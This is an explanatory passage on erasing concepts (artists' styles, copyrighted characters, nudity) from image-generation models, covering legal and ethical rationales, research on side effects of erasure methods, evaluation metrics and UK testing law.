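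Erasing a name makes most sense for this injury. The harm comes from the link between the name and the pictures, which people create partly by typing the name into a generator and posting the result with the prompt. A prompt-specific edit gives them less reason to do so. It restricts others little, since other artists can still work in a similar style and users can still ask for watercolour or art nouveau. The reply about competition is also weak here, because a rival painter does not need McKernan's name to compete.

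Artists can also suffer when people mistake their real work for AI output. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) cites an analysis of social media posts in which artists described this distrust growing. Artists who work on commission are especially exposed. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) points out that their clients pay for skill and labour as well as the picture, and may want sketches or a demonstration as evidence. A model that imitates an illustrator well could make clients more suspicious of that illustrator's work. But clients can now suspect any polished picture, so erasing one name from one model would do little to reassure them.

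## Whether a model can be edited to match a legal or moral category

A developer may decide that a model should no longer respond to Kelly McKernan's name, or should stop drawing Mickey Mouse, but the model's weights contain no "Mickey Mouse" file to delete. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that edits cannot be relied on to match categories like these. They use "machine unlearning" to mean both removal and suppression. They are more than thirty computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, including the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson and David Bau, who helped create ESD.

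### Five mismatches

The group describes five mismatches between what people want from an edit and what the methods can do. Some of their examples concern text, but each mismatch also occurs with pictures:

1. Suppression is no substitute for removal. If a photographer objects to training, a model that no longer imitates the photographer has still learned from the photographs.
2. Removal does not guarantee suppression. A developer can retrain a model without any copyrighted picture of Spider-Man, but photographs of people in Halloween costumes may be enough for it to draw him.
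3. A model is not the same as its outputs. Researchers usually judge an edit by typing prompts and looking at the pictures, but a user can supply whatever the model lacks, for instance by describing Spider-Man's suit in detail.
4. An output is not the same as its use. One person hangs a picture of Spider-Man in a child's bedroom, and another prints the same picture on T-shirts and sells them.
5. Edits have side effects. An edit that suppresses Spider-Man may also spoil other superheroes who wear red and blue.

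Some newer editing methods reduce side effects, but even better methods can't control what people do with an image, such as selling it on a T-shirt, because that happens after the model has generated it.

### Mickey Mouse in holiday photographs

*CommonCanvas* (2024) presents a family of image models trained on about 70 million pictures, all with Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work under certain conditions. Its developers wanted to avoid the problem they show in Stable Diffusion 2, which drew a recognisable Elsa from Disney's *Frozen* when prompted for her. Their training set is less than 3% of the size of the LAION dataset, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that includes this research. Even so, people who compared the results rated the largest CommonCanvas model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2.

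Bogen and colleagues think a court could still find the figure CommonCanvas drew for the prompt "Mickey Mouse" substantially similar to Disney's character. The model's training data included no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey, but it did include people's own photographs, such as those from Disney World. The photographers could license their photographs but not Disney's character. The captions may also have contributed, because many of the pictures came without them and the developers used another AI model to write them. That model may have learned the name "Mickey Mouse" elsewhere.

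There are other examples besides Mickey. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man from a CommonCanvas model. The researchers set the guidance scale to between 10 and 20, well above the usual 7.5, so ordinary users might get weaker likenesses. Still, leaving the studios' own images out of the training data did not prevent the model from producing recognisable characters.

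Removing particular works from the training data can still leave a character in the model. To remove Mickey Mouse, a developer would also have to find holiday photographs that include him and pictures of Mickey toys, costumes and birthday cakes. Even then, the model might generate him by combining features of other cartoon mice, and removing those mice as well would erase far more than Disney owns.

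Erasing the idea of Mickey Mouse from a finished model also removes more than copyright protects. The version of Mickey in the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* has been in the public domain in the United States since 2024, while later versions are still in copyright. An edit aimed at the name would probably suppress both.

CommonCanvas also weakens an argument that AI companies might use in court. A company accused of copying could train a second model without the plaintiff's works, show that it produces a similar picture, and argue that those works made no difference. But the second model may have learned from photographs or copies of the same works. A different picture would not prove that the works did make a difference either, because two models trained on identical data can respond differently to the same prompt.

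### Parody, fair use and licences

Even a program that recognised Mickey Mouse perfectly could not recognise infringement, because infringement also depends on who uses a picture and how. A cartoonist who mocks Disney's political influence by publishing a picture of Mickey as a lobbyist handing a politician a bag of money may have a good fair use defence. A shop that prints the same picture on mugs may not. A company with a licence from Disney needs no defence, and someone who makes the picture but shows it to nobody is unlikely to face liability.

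Bogen and colleagues point out that none of the methods they describe can tell fair use from unfair use, which courts also struggle to do. The purpose of the copying and its effect on the market are not visible in the picture, and a developer edits the weights before either exists. A model could perhaps treat prompts containing the word "parody" differently, but users would then add the word to get around the restriction.

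Similarity is also hard to turn into a rule for a program. Copying a colour scheme may matter for one work and be harmless for another. An edit that stops the model from reproducing one picture of Mickey Mouse may not stop it from reproducing another.

Moral categories can depend on context in the same way. A couple may want a nude portrait of themselves, but the same portrait would be abuse if a stranger made it without their consent. Editing a model can suppress nudity, but it can't separate portraits made with consent from those made without it.

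### When removal is the right response

Removal makes sense when training on an image is wrong in itself, whatever the resulting model can generate. Child sexual abuse images are the clearest case, and intimate pictures of people who never agreed to share them are another. Bogen and colleagues say that removing unlawful images may be necessary but won't guarantee safe outputs.

Removing creators' work from the training data and retraining the model also answers the complaint that they never consented to training. If that is their only complaint, it may not matter that the retrained model can still produce something similar, as long as it learned from people who agreed to the training. This is awkward for painters, who would have to accept a model that imitates them after learning from willing imitators.

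The developer must first decide which pictures to remove. A person who withdraws their pictures may appear alone in some, with relatives in others and in the background of a stranger's photograph. Removing only the portraits leaves many pictures of them in the training data, but removing every picture affects other people, who may have wanted theirs included. To limit the cost of retraining, a developer could collect many requests and retrain once for all of them.

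The law sometimes accepts suppression instead of deletion. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google had to hide certain search results on its European sites but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. A developer therefore needs to know what a particular law requires before choosing a method.

### Vehicle, car and red car

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, measured how far edits miss their targets. Their benchmark is a hierarchy of 11 broad classes, such as vehicle, divided into 79 everyday objects, such as car and bus. Each object has more specific versions, such as a red car or a small wooden car. A prompt can include one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, or leave any of them out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts for each object and 5,056 in total.

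Under the hierarchy, erasing "car" should also erase red cars but leave buses alone. The researchers tested six methods, including ESD, UCE and RECE, and made four pictures for each prompt. They then used image-recognition models to check what the pictures showed. The table gives one checker's results for Stable Diffusion 1.4; the other three gave similar figures wherever the researchers used them.

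| What the researchers measured | Before erasure | After erasure, range for six methods | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures that show the erased object when the prompt names it or a version of it | 93% | 23–34% | 0% |
| Pictures that correctly show other objects | 92% | 53–67% | No change |
| Pictures that show a vehicle when the prompt names a type of vehicle, after erasing "vehicle" | 96% | 92–95% | 0% |
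| Pictures in which the erased object's colour, size or material appears on another object | 35% | 52–61% | No increase |

Erasing a concept sometimes failed to remove it or affected other things the models drew. After the researchers erased "bird", the models still drew red birds. After they erased "blue couch", the models could no longer draw a blue chair. In another test, they erased "bench", asked for a wooden bench and a bird, and got a wooden bird.

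Erasing the word "vehicle" hardly affected requests for particular vehicles. This result matters most for legal and moral categories, which are usually broad. Erasing "superhero", for example, would probably do little to stop a model from drawing Spider-Man. The edits worked better for the class of indoor items, but 57% to 62% of the pictures still showed such an item.

A developer could instead list every version of a target and erase them all. When researchers erased all 63 versions of each target at once, the model still produced some couches and teddy bears. Erasing the versions one after another worked better. Either way, the developer must think of every version in advance, which is much harder for a person's style than for a couch.

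The benchmark tests older versions of Stable Diffusion and covers only common objects with simple properties, not characters, artists or sexual content. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well an edit would suppress Mickey Mouse in a current model.

### Cameras, goldfish and dog breeds

Saha and colleagues found that the damage was worst for concepts close to the target. Tests with ordinary photo captions can miss this, because most captions describe things unrelated to the target. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore measure whether a model can still draw things that resemble the target or appear in similar settings.

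Erasing one concept can make a model worse at drawing others. In the researchers' tests, the original model drew a recognisable camera 93% of the time. This fell to 68% after ESD erased "gun", and to 40% with Co-Erasing, a method that learns the target from pictures as well as words, perhaps because people hold cameras and guns in similar ways. Erasing "tench", a freshwater fish, with UCE reduced recognisable goldfish from 98% to 60%. The researchers' own method, TICoE, kept cameras at 92% and goldfish at 96%, and none of the ordinary test prompts produced a gun.

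Li and colleagues also gave UCE a larger set of descriptions of guns to erase. Deliberate attempts to bring the gun back then succeeded 20% of the time, down from 36%. But the edit became much less precise, with the preservation score, apparently for cameras, falling from 87% to 40%.

Neighbouring concepts suffer because a model does not store each concept separately. What it has learned about Snoopy includes a good deal about cartoon characters in general. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* tries to separate the two. An earlier method represents Snoopy as a direction $t$ inside the cross-attention layers and subtracts that direction from the signals there. The newer method, CARE, subtracts a different direction:

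$$d = \left(\frac{1}{M}B^{\top}B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

Each row of $B$ represents one of $M$ concepts the developer wants to keep, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that Snoopy shares with those concepts, so the program mainly subtracts what is specific to Snoopy. A smaller $\gamma$ protects those concepts more.

Erasing Snoopy with an older method called MACE also changed pictures of Mickey Mouse, by 118 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of pictures, where zero means no difference. Erasing Snoopy with CARE changed them by about 4. However, when the researchers erased Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE suppressed Mickey less well than the method it builds on.

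Longer erasure lists can do much more damage. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased ten dog breeds at once and tested the model on the others, all of which it had drawn recognisably before. After UCE, only 10% of the pictures of those other breeds were recognisable. The researchers' own method, which looks up a target's neighbours and protects them, raised this to 92%, but the erased breeds still appeared in 27% of the pictures when the model was asked for them.

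One of the ten was the chow, for which the program looked up the wrong neighbours. Its list included Shou Zi Chew, TikTok's chief executive, but no dogs. Searching for "Chow (Dog Breed)" instead produced sensible neighbours. The program could make the same mistake with an illustrator who shares a name with a footballer or a town.

### From an illustrator's name to a whole medium

A roughly similar hierarchy to the one for vehicles runs from painting, Greg Rutkowski's medium, to fantasy art, his genre, to his name. Nobody would erase painting to satisfy one painter, and his name might still produce paintings if the edit worked as badly as the one for "vehicle". Erasing fantasy art would affect thousands of other artists. Erasing his name does the least damage, but a user can still describe his style in a prompt.

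But styles do not form a neat hierarchy in the way that every car is a vehicle, because a model can apply Rutkowski's style to unrelated subjects, such as an office. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) tests the erasure of Van Gogh against other painters' names, the label "post-impressionist art", and subjects such as cypress trees and wheat fields. Its labels for Andy Warhol include "screen printing", a technique that many artists use. An edit that makes the model worse at depicting cypress trees or imitating screen printing affects something that neither artist could own.

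Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, compared erasing more than 70 styles with erasing similar numbers of objects and celebrities. They copied one cross-attention layer at a time from an edited model into the original to measure how much of the erasure each of the 16 layers produced. The most important layer accounted for 72% of the effect for celebrities, 26% for objects and 21% for styles. A famous face therefore seems easier to target precisely than a style.

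The researchers also measured the damage to 24 other concepts, eight of which were close to the target. Those eight accounted for about 39% of the damage from erasing an object and about 35% from erasing a style, compared with the 33% expected if the damage were spread evenly. The difference between objects and styles is modest, but it suggests that protecting a list of closely related concepts will miss much of the harm from erasing a style. The researchers propose suppressing a style only while the model is responding to a request for that style, which leaves other requests unaffected.

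*SHIFT* (2026) tries to erase McKernan's style from a newer model, FLUX.1, while keeping the other modern styles from the original ESD tests. It describes artists' styles as "densely packed" in the model's representation of prompts.

Shi and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify the artist in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It recognised McKernan's style in 80% of the pictures meant to imitate it before erasure and 55% after their edit. Its accuracy on other artists rose from 83% to 90%, but an edit has no obvious reason to improve other artists' styles, so differences of a few points may be noise. After a different edit, ESD-x, GPT-5 still recognised McKernan's style in 81% of the pictures, and its accuracy on other artists fell to 69%. On this evidence, ESD-x would not have helped McKernan and might have harmed the other artists.

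*Opt-In Art* (2024) removes the broadest category, art as a whole, from the training data. It starts with a collection of photographs and uses captions and automatic image comparison to find and discard those that show artworks. In samples of 10,000 pictures, the number containing art fell from 315 to 72. Applying this rule doesn't require deciding who owns which style, but some tapestries, logos and sculptures still got through. The rule also excludes the work of willing artists unless they supply examples afterwards.

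### Model, service or use

Bogen and colleagues conclude that editing the model is only one way to control what people do with it. A company can also filter prompts and pictures or set rules for users, and courts can judge what a user did. They compare image models to personal computers, which people can use to commit fraud or write a musical, and nobody has found a reliable way to build a computer that allows every use except the illegal ones.

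Controls on a service can follow a legal category more closely than an edit to the model can. For example, a company could let Disney's own staff generate Mickey Mouse, or restore a parody after its maker complains. But a filter has to recognise Mickey to block him, so the company would still hold information about the character even if the model no longer contained any. Rules for users can follow the category more closely still, because they can forbid people to sell pictures of Mickey without forbidding them to make the pictures.

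A business that builds a website on a model with openly released weights can add its own filter, but someone who runs the model at home doesn't have to. This is a good reason to accept some imprecision in an edit to the model itself.

How much imprecision is reasonable in an edit depends on what would happen without it. Disney can sue someone who sells Mickey Mouse mugs, wherever they made the picture, and an imprecise edit would also block lawful parody. For copyrighted characters, it therefore seems better to rely mainly on services and courts. This reasoning does not apply to fake sexual images of children, because a lawsuit cannot undo the injury.

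## How removal can be checked under each rationale

How a developer should check an edit depends on the reason for making it. If the aim is to avoid infringement, the developer has to compare the model's pictures with particular protected works. If the aim is to prevent harm, the developer needs to measure how often the model still makes harmful pictures and how bad they are. If the reason is that an artist never consented to training, the evidence has to come from the training data, because no picture can show that the developer left the artist's work out.

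Most erasure papers use much the same tests, whatever their reason for erasure. The researchers prompt the edited model, and a program scores the pictures. This checks removal fairly well under the harm rationale, but much less well under copyright and hardly at all under consent to training.

### What a nudity detector counts

Researchers usually measure nudity with NudeNet, a free program that finds body parts in pictures. Gong and colleagues ran it on one picture for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts. It found 646 exposed body parts in pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 66 in pictures from the model after they edited it with their method, RECE.

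These totals include feet, bellies and armpits, which account for 342 of the 646 before removal and 48 of the 66 after. The count for breasts, genitals and buttocks alone fell from 304 to 18, so RECE did slightly better on these than the headline figure suggests. But bellies can matter too, since the woman suing xAI complained about a bikini picture.

The count also depends on the minimum confidence score at which the program reports a body part. Gong and colleagues set this threshold at 0.6 here and at 0.45 in another test. Using the same model and prompts, Gandikota and colleagues reported 796 pictures with exposed body parts, which is more than the total number of body parts Gong and colleagues counted. The two teams must have set up the detector or the count differently, so comparing methods within one paper is safer than comparing them between papers.

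A bigger problem for the harm rationale is that NudeNet cannot identify the person in a picture. A model that produced twenty images of invented people with bare midriffs would score worse than one that produced two convincing fake nudes of a real schoolteacher, although the second model would do far more harm.

### Why male nudity was harder to erase

Gong and colleagues also counted female and male body parts separately, including only breasts or chests and genitals. The percentages are reductions from the original model.

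| Model | Female parts | Male parts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 204 | 56 |
| RECE | 8 (−96%) | 10 (−82%) |
| ESD | 15 (−93%) | 13 (−77%) |
| UCE | 37 (−82%) | 27 (−52%) |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium strength | 77 (−62%) | 37 (−34%) |
| Method from *Ablating Concepts* | 7 (−97%) | 19 (−66%) |
| Selective Amnesia, a slower training method | 48 (−76%) | 4 (−93%) |

Every method except Selective Amnesia removed male nudity less well than female nudity. The researchers attribute this to the target word, "nudity". When they generated 60 pictures from the original model using only that word as the prompt, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male. An edit that erases whatever the model associates with the word will therefore remove mostly female nudity.

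Some of the remaining male nudity is probably detector error. Gandikota and colleagues found that NudeNet often reports male genitals that aren't there, and when they checked the images by hand, ESD had removed all male genitals. But the gap also appears when only chests are counted, where RECE cut the female count by 96% and the male count by 87%.

Bare chests make up 46 of the 56 male body parts in the original model's pictures. Many people would not call a shirtless man nude, so a developer could reasonably leave those pictures alone. But a sexual fake can humiliate a man as well as a woman, so a developer who wants to prevent such fakes needs a more precise target than "nudity". Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, erase "naked person" and then test six phrases, including "naked man" and "nude woman". Such a test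 can show whether erasure works better for one sex than the other if researchers report the results for each phrase separately.

### What a hundred clean pictures prove

Chatthee and colleagues generate 100 pictures of each erased concept and report the share in which a detector still finds it. Suppose it finds the concept in none of them. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 100 clean pictures in a row is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

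$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3%. If users made a million pictures with similar prompts, up to 30,000 could still show the target. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 clean pictures. The calculation assumes a perfect detector. If it misses a fifth of the pictures that show the target, the 3% bound rises to about 3.7%.

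Whether 3% is good enough depends on the rationale. An illustrator might be content if typing their name rarely brings up their style. For sexual fakes of real people, 3% would be far too high.

The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. If a hundred pictures generated from "naked person" contain no nudity, a developer still learns little about prompts that lead to nudity without mentioning it. Researchers have also often recovered concepts that an edit seemed to have erased.

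Finding no trace of the target can even be a sign that the edit damaged the model. Chatthee and colleagues tried three methods on the newer model FLUX, with Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse as targets. Detectors found none of the targets after ESD, and found them in 1% of pictures after the researchers' own method. But ESD changed the model's other pictures about six times as much, on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of pictures. A detection rate is therefore of little use without a second test of what else the edit changed, including neighbouring concepts.

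### When the test is a crime

Generating even a hundred test pictures is a problem when the target is child sexual abuse material. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that it is illegal in Britain to create, possess or distribute such images, including AI-generated ones. A tester who asks a model for such an image therefore makes an illegal picture if the edit has failed. The government told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution for this, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

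The Act lets ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online, to carry out such testing, according to the government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The testers could then examine a model before its release, the BBC reports in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The plan also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025).

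The Act does not authorise anyone until ministers make regulations, which require Parliament's approval, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

US law is less clear. Older criminal statutes cover the images, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not set up a scheme for authorising testers. American and British law on AI abuse images also differ, as *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) explains for forensic investigators. A British authorisation would not protect a tester from prosecution in America.

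Developers without authorisation can still test for lawful outputs, such as images of nude adults. This is a practical argument for erasing sexual content in general from downloadable models. The tests would still give only indirect evidence about unlawful outputs. RECE's results for women and men show that an edit can work better for one group of people than for another.

### Distance scores for artists' styles

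For styles, Gong and colleagues used LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. It compares them patch by patch with a neural network, and zero means no difference. The researchers gave the original and edited models the same prompts, measured how much each picture changed, and calculated:

$$\text{LPIPS}_d = \text{LPIPS}_e - \text{LPIPS}_u$$

Here $\text{LPIPS}_e$ is the average change in pictures for the erased artist, and $\text{LPIPS}_u$ is the average change for other artists.

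In an invented example, edit A changes the erased artist's pictures by 0.50 and other artists' by 0.30, while edit B changes them by 0.25 and 0.05. Subtracting the second number from the first gives both edits a score of 0.20, but the artist who asked for erasure would probably prefer A, and all the other artists would prefer B. The subtraction weights the two kinds of change equally, which is a value judgement that the score alone doesn't show.

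Something similar happened with Van Gogh. ESD-x changed his pictures more than RECE did (0.40 against 0.31), but it scored lower because it also changed other artists' pictures more (0.26 against 0.08).

LPIPS also measures how much an image has changed rather than whether a style is gone. If the edited model is prompted with "Van Gogh" and generates a different village under the same swirling sky, the LPIPS distance may be large even though the style remains.

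### Who decides what looks like Van Gogh?

CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, comes closer to measuring style. Researchers can give it a generated picture and labels for several artists, and count how often the right artist's labels score highest. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* reports that this accuracy, averaged over five famous painters, was 79.5% before erasure, 11.7% after the paper's own edit and 21% after ESD.

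One weakness of using CLIP to check whether a style has been removed is that Stable Diffusion 1.4 processes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so the generator and the checker rely on the same learned meaning of "Van Gogh". CLIP's training may also have covered too little of a working illustrator's art for it to identify the style even before erasure. Chatthee and colleagues use a newer model that chooses among 1,119 artists. They checked that it was over 99% accurate on their targets, but these were all famous painters (Van Gogh, Picasso, Monet and Jackson Pollock). ArtSavant, which compares a whole set of generated pictures with an artist's real paintings, would suit lesser-known artists better if they supplied enough of their work.

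The choice of labels can also greatly change the result. Gandikota and colleagues used an image classifier that recognised a cassette player in 15.6% of the original model's pictures and in 0.6% after ESD. The double-projections paper also accepted the label "tape player" and reported 78% before ESD and 20.5% after. Other details of the two tests may have differed, but the extra label probably explains much of the gap. Labels are even harder to choose for a painter's style, because there is no agreed list of what belongs to it.

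### Asking people

Gandikota and colleagues also asked 13 people to judge styles. Each participant saw five real works by one of the five modern artists or series in the main experiment, then a sixth picture. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth. The paper's results chart labels these ratings as similarity, which is slightly different because a picture can look very similar to an artist's work and still be an obvious fake.

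| Source of the further picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The same artist | 3.85 |
| A similar human artist | 3.16 |
| Original Stable Diffusion, prompted with the artist's name | 3.21 |
| Same kind of prompt, after ESD-x erased the artist | 1.12 |
| Same kind of prompt, with Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 |
| Same kind of prompt, with an instruction to avoid the artist's style | 2.22 |
| Same kind of prompt, after ESD-x erased a different artist | 2.92 |

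People in the study found the model's imitations about as convincing as the work of a similar human painter, and ESD-x made them much less convincing. The researchers point out that the imitations scored higher than the human work, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

ESD-x may have erased too much. If it had removed only what was distinctive about Kelly McKernan's work, the results might still have looked roughly like the work of Kirbi Fagan, the similar artist in the study, and scored about 3. The actual rating of 1.12 suggests that it also removed features many artists share. The rating for artists whom nobody had tried to erase fell from 3.21 before the edit to 2.92 after it, which suggests a small loss for them too.

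Thirteen people is a small group, and a later test with an AI judge suggests the opposite. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5 still recognised McKernan's style in 81% of pictures after ESD-x. The two studies used different prompts and questions, and the human ratings are averages over five targets, but the findings are still hard to reconcile if people saw almost no resemblance. McKernan would need a test on McKernan's own work, with judges who know it.

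Every generated picture in the user study came from a prompt that named an artist. The study is therefore relevant to a complaint about the use of an artist's name, but it does not test whether the model still produces the style when users describe it without naming the artist.

### Checking for infringement

None of these style tests checks for copyright infringement. A copyright check has to start from a list of protected works. For each work, the tester generates many pictures with prompts likely to reproduce it, picks the closest matches and compares their details with the original, as the judge did with Steinberg's street. A distance score can help find the closest matches, but it may miss a mirrored copy, which differs from the original in almost every patch.

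Characters are easier to look for. Chatthee and colleagues give each picture to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and ask whether the picture contains Mickey Mouse. A yes is useful evidence, but it doesn't show whether the character is the 1928 Mickey or a later version, or whether the picture is a parody or a copy.

Because similarity is hard to turn into a rule that a program can apply, judges would have to decide how much weight to give researchers' tests. Under privacy law, Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to ask whether a company made a reasonable effort and how hard it is to extract the suppressed information. A developer can meet that standard more easily than it can prove a model will never infringe copyright.

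Infringement can also be rare. In the Suno case, GEMA made as many as 176 attempts per song. If a model reproduces a work once in 176 attempts on average, a test of 100 pictures has about a 57% chance of missing it.

### Proof about training data

Outputs can sometimes prove that a developer used an artist's work, but they can't prove that it didn't, however many are checked. A near-exact copy of an obscure painting is strong evidence that the painting, or a copy of it, was in the training data. But a suppressed model may have learned from hundreds of an artist's paintings and show none of them. A recognizable character isn't proof of training on its owner's pictures either, since CommonCanvas drew Mickey Mouse without having trained on Disney's own.

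Researchers have also built statistical tests that try to determine whether a model trained on a particular item, but Bogen and colleagues warn that randomness in training makes this difficult.

Artists therefore need the developer to produce a complete list of the training files, with evidence that the released model was trained on those files and no others. Someone then has to search the list for the artist's work. A search by name will miss pictures reposted without credit, and image-matching software makes mistakes. Training datasets also tend not to group pictures by the person they came from.

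Some removal methods come with a mathematical proof that the changed model is close to one retrained without the data. But Bogen and colleagues note that researchers designed nearly all of these methods for models that sort things into categories, and that these methods do not carry over easily to image generators. For now, an artist who wants proof needs to see the data, as the film studios will under the court order against Midjourney.

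### Who could do the checking

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can check best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data and, on a hosted service, users' requests | How often harmful pictures appear | Chooses the tests and wants to pass them |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the developer or the law allows | Whether the developer's results hold up | Needs access, and legal permission for some tests |
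| Rights-holder | Their own works and the public product | Whether a name still works, or a picture copies a work | Cannot see the training data and may look too hard for copies |
| Court expert | Whatever a judge orders the parties to hand over | Whether a work was in the training data | Usually arrives years after the training |

Developers should run the harm tests because they can do so before release and at the necessary scale. They should publish the prompts, the detector and its threshold so that an auditor can repeat the tests. An auditor in Britain also needs authorisation from ministers to test for abuse images.

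Downloadable models are easier for outsiders to check because anyone can run the edited model. On a hosted service, a rights-holder who gets no picture of Yoda can't tell whether the company edited the model or only blocked the request. The difference is very important if a court treats the model itself as a copy, but hardly matters to someone who cares only about new pictures.

Artists are well placed to check whether a generator still imitates their work. Kelly McKernan, for example, could type "Kelly McKernan" into it, see the results within minutes, and probably judge the likeness better than CLIP does. McKernan might have to sue, however, to find out whether the paintings were in the training data.

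## Seven cases on which the views can be compared, and rules for combining them

The developer has to decide what to erase before anyone can check an edit. The table applies the three views to seven possible targets, based on the law and evidence in early December 2026. Several entries are judgements, and supporters of the same view could disagree about them.

The consent view, as artists put it, concerns creators. The last column also counts the wishes of people who appear in pictures, because someone who may refuse to let a model imitate their brushwork can surely refuse to let it generate nude images of them.

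| Target | Law | Harm | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | Keep | Keep | Keep, since nobody can speak for him |
| A living illustrator's style | Keep the style; the law on names is unsettled | Erase the name if imitations mislead buyers or bury the artist's own work | Erase the name if the artist objects, and leave their work out of training if they refuse that |
| An animation studio's look | Keep the look, suppress protected characters | Keep | Erase the studio's name if the studio objects |
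| Mickey Mouse | In the US, keep the 1928–1930 versions and suppress original features of later ones | Keep | Suppress the versions Disney still owns, if a company's wishes count |
| Nudity in general | Keep | Keep on a service that checks pictures, erase from downloadable weights | Keep, if nobody in the picture objects |
| Sexual images of an identifiable adult made without consent | Prevent in the EU and Britain; US federal law covers publication | Prevent | Prevent |
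| Sexual images of children | Prevent | Prevent | Prevent, since a child cannot consent |

Van Gogh's style, which researchers have erased in many papers, is the only target that would stay in the model under all three views. Under all three, no model should make sexual images of children. The views nearly agree on fake sexual images of adults, but a developer who followed only US federal law could leave the model unchanged and rely on prosecutors to pursue whoever published the images.

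### A living illustrator

When a living illustrator asks a developer to erase their style, the law gives the developer little reason to agree. The evidence of harm supports erasing the name more than the style. Respect for creators' consent is a reason to erase the name on request, even if the illustrator has lost nothing.

A prompt-specific edit to the name therefore nearly satisfies everyone. A strict supporter of the legal view would still object that the developer has no mandate to make it, but users lose little because they can still describe the style in words.

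A harder case is an illustrator who wants to stay in the model. She enjoys the attention and gets commissions from it, but forgers use her name to sell generated pictures as her originals. The harm to buyers is a reason to erase her name, but she wants it kept. Her wishes should probably take priority, because the buyers can pursue the forgers for fraud, and erasing her name would punish her for what the forgers did.

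### An animation studio

Using a studio's name in a prompt can produce its characters as well as its style. On the legal view, a developer who gets a complaint from Studio Ghibli should suppress Totoro, the large furry spirit from one of its films, but keep the soft painted skies. The harm view gives little reason to erase either, since few of the people who turned family photographs into Ghibli-style pictures in 2025 would otherwise have paid the studio for one. On the consent view, the studio may withdraw its name.

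The studio has much less authority over the look. An animator who has left may want clients to generate pictures in the style the animator helped invent, and a global edit at the studio's request would override that wish. Weakening the model's response to the studio's name avoids most of this problem. It would probably also weaken the model's ability to generate Totoro, but the studio is unlikely to object to that.

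### Which Mickey Mouse?

The name "Mickey Mouse" covers dozens of versions of one character, and the set in the US public domain changes every year. Mickey's first films, *Steamboat Willie* and the silent *Plane Crazy*, date from 1928 and entered the US public domain on 1 January 2024, according to Jenkins's *Mickey, Disney, and the Public Domain*. The 1929 films followed a year later. In them he first wears white gloves and speaks his first words, "Hot dogs! Hot dogs!", according to Jenkins and Boyle's *Public Domain Day 2025*.

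Axios' *Betty Boop, Mickey Mouse works enter the public domain in 2026* (2025) reports that another nine cartoons entered the public domain in January 2026. That makes 24 cartoons and six comic strips, according to LLRX's *January 1, 2026 is Public Domain Day* (2025), which reprints Jenkins and Boyle's survey for the year.

Copyright in a later version covers only what is new in it, and only if the addition is original enough. Mickey's red shorts and high-pitched voice both came later. Jenkins and Boyle think neither would qualify by itself, because choosing one bright colour takes little creativity and a high-pitched voice resembles the squeak of a real mouse. They accept that reasonable people could disagree.

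Some later works are also free because nobody seems to have renewed their copyright, including more than a thousand comic strips from 1930 to 1935. Only the material that was new in each strip is free on this basis, and anything taken from earlier works may still be in copyright. For example, anyone can apparently use the butterfly that turns into Princess Minnie in a 1934 strip, but the same strip puts Mickey in a giant's coffee cup, a scene from a 1933 cartoon that is still in copyright. An edit that starts from the words "Mickey Mouse" cannot separate the free material from the protected material.

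Disney also has trade marks in Mickey's name and image, but these prevent only uses likely to confuse buyers. Jenkins and Boyle add that the US Supreme Court has refused to let trade marks become "a species of mutant copyright law".

It is less clear how courts would apply this to the early Mickey. In September 2025 the American law firm Morgan & Morgan asked a court to confirm that it could use him in an advertisement. The firm dropped the case in November before Disney responded, according to Bloomberg Law's *Injury Firm Drops Steamboat Willie Ad Suit Against Disney* (2025). *Trademark’s Role After Copyright Expiration* notes that this left the question without a ruling.

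The answer also depends on the country, as it does for early Picassos. Jenkins writes that *Steamboat Willie* appears to be in the public domain in some countries and under copyright in others.

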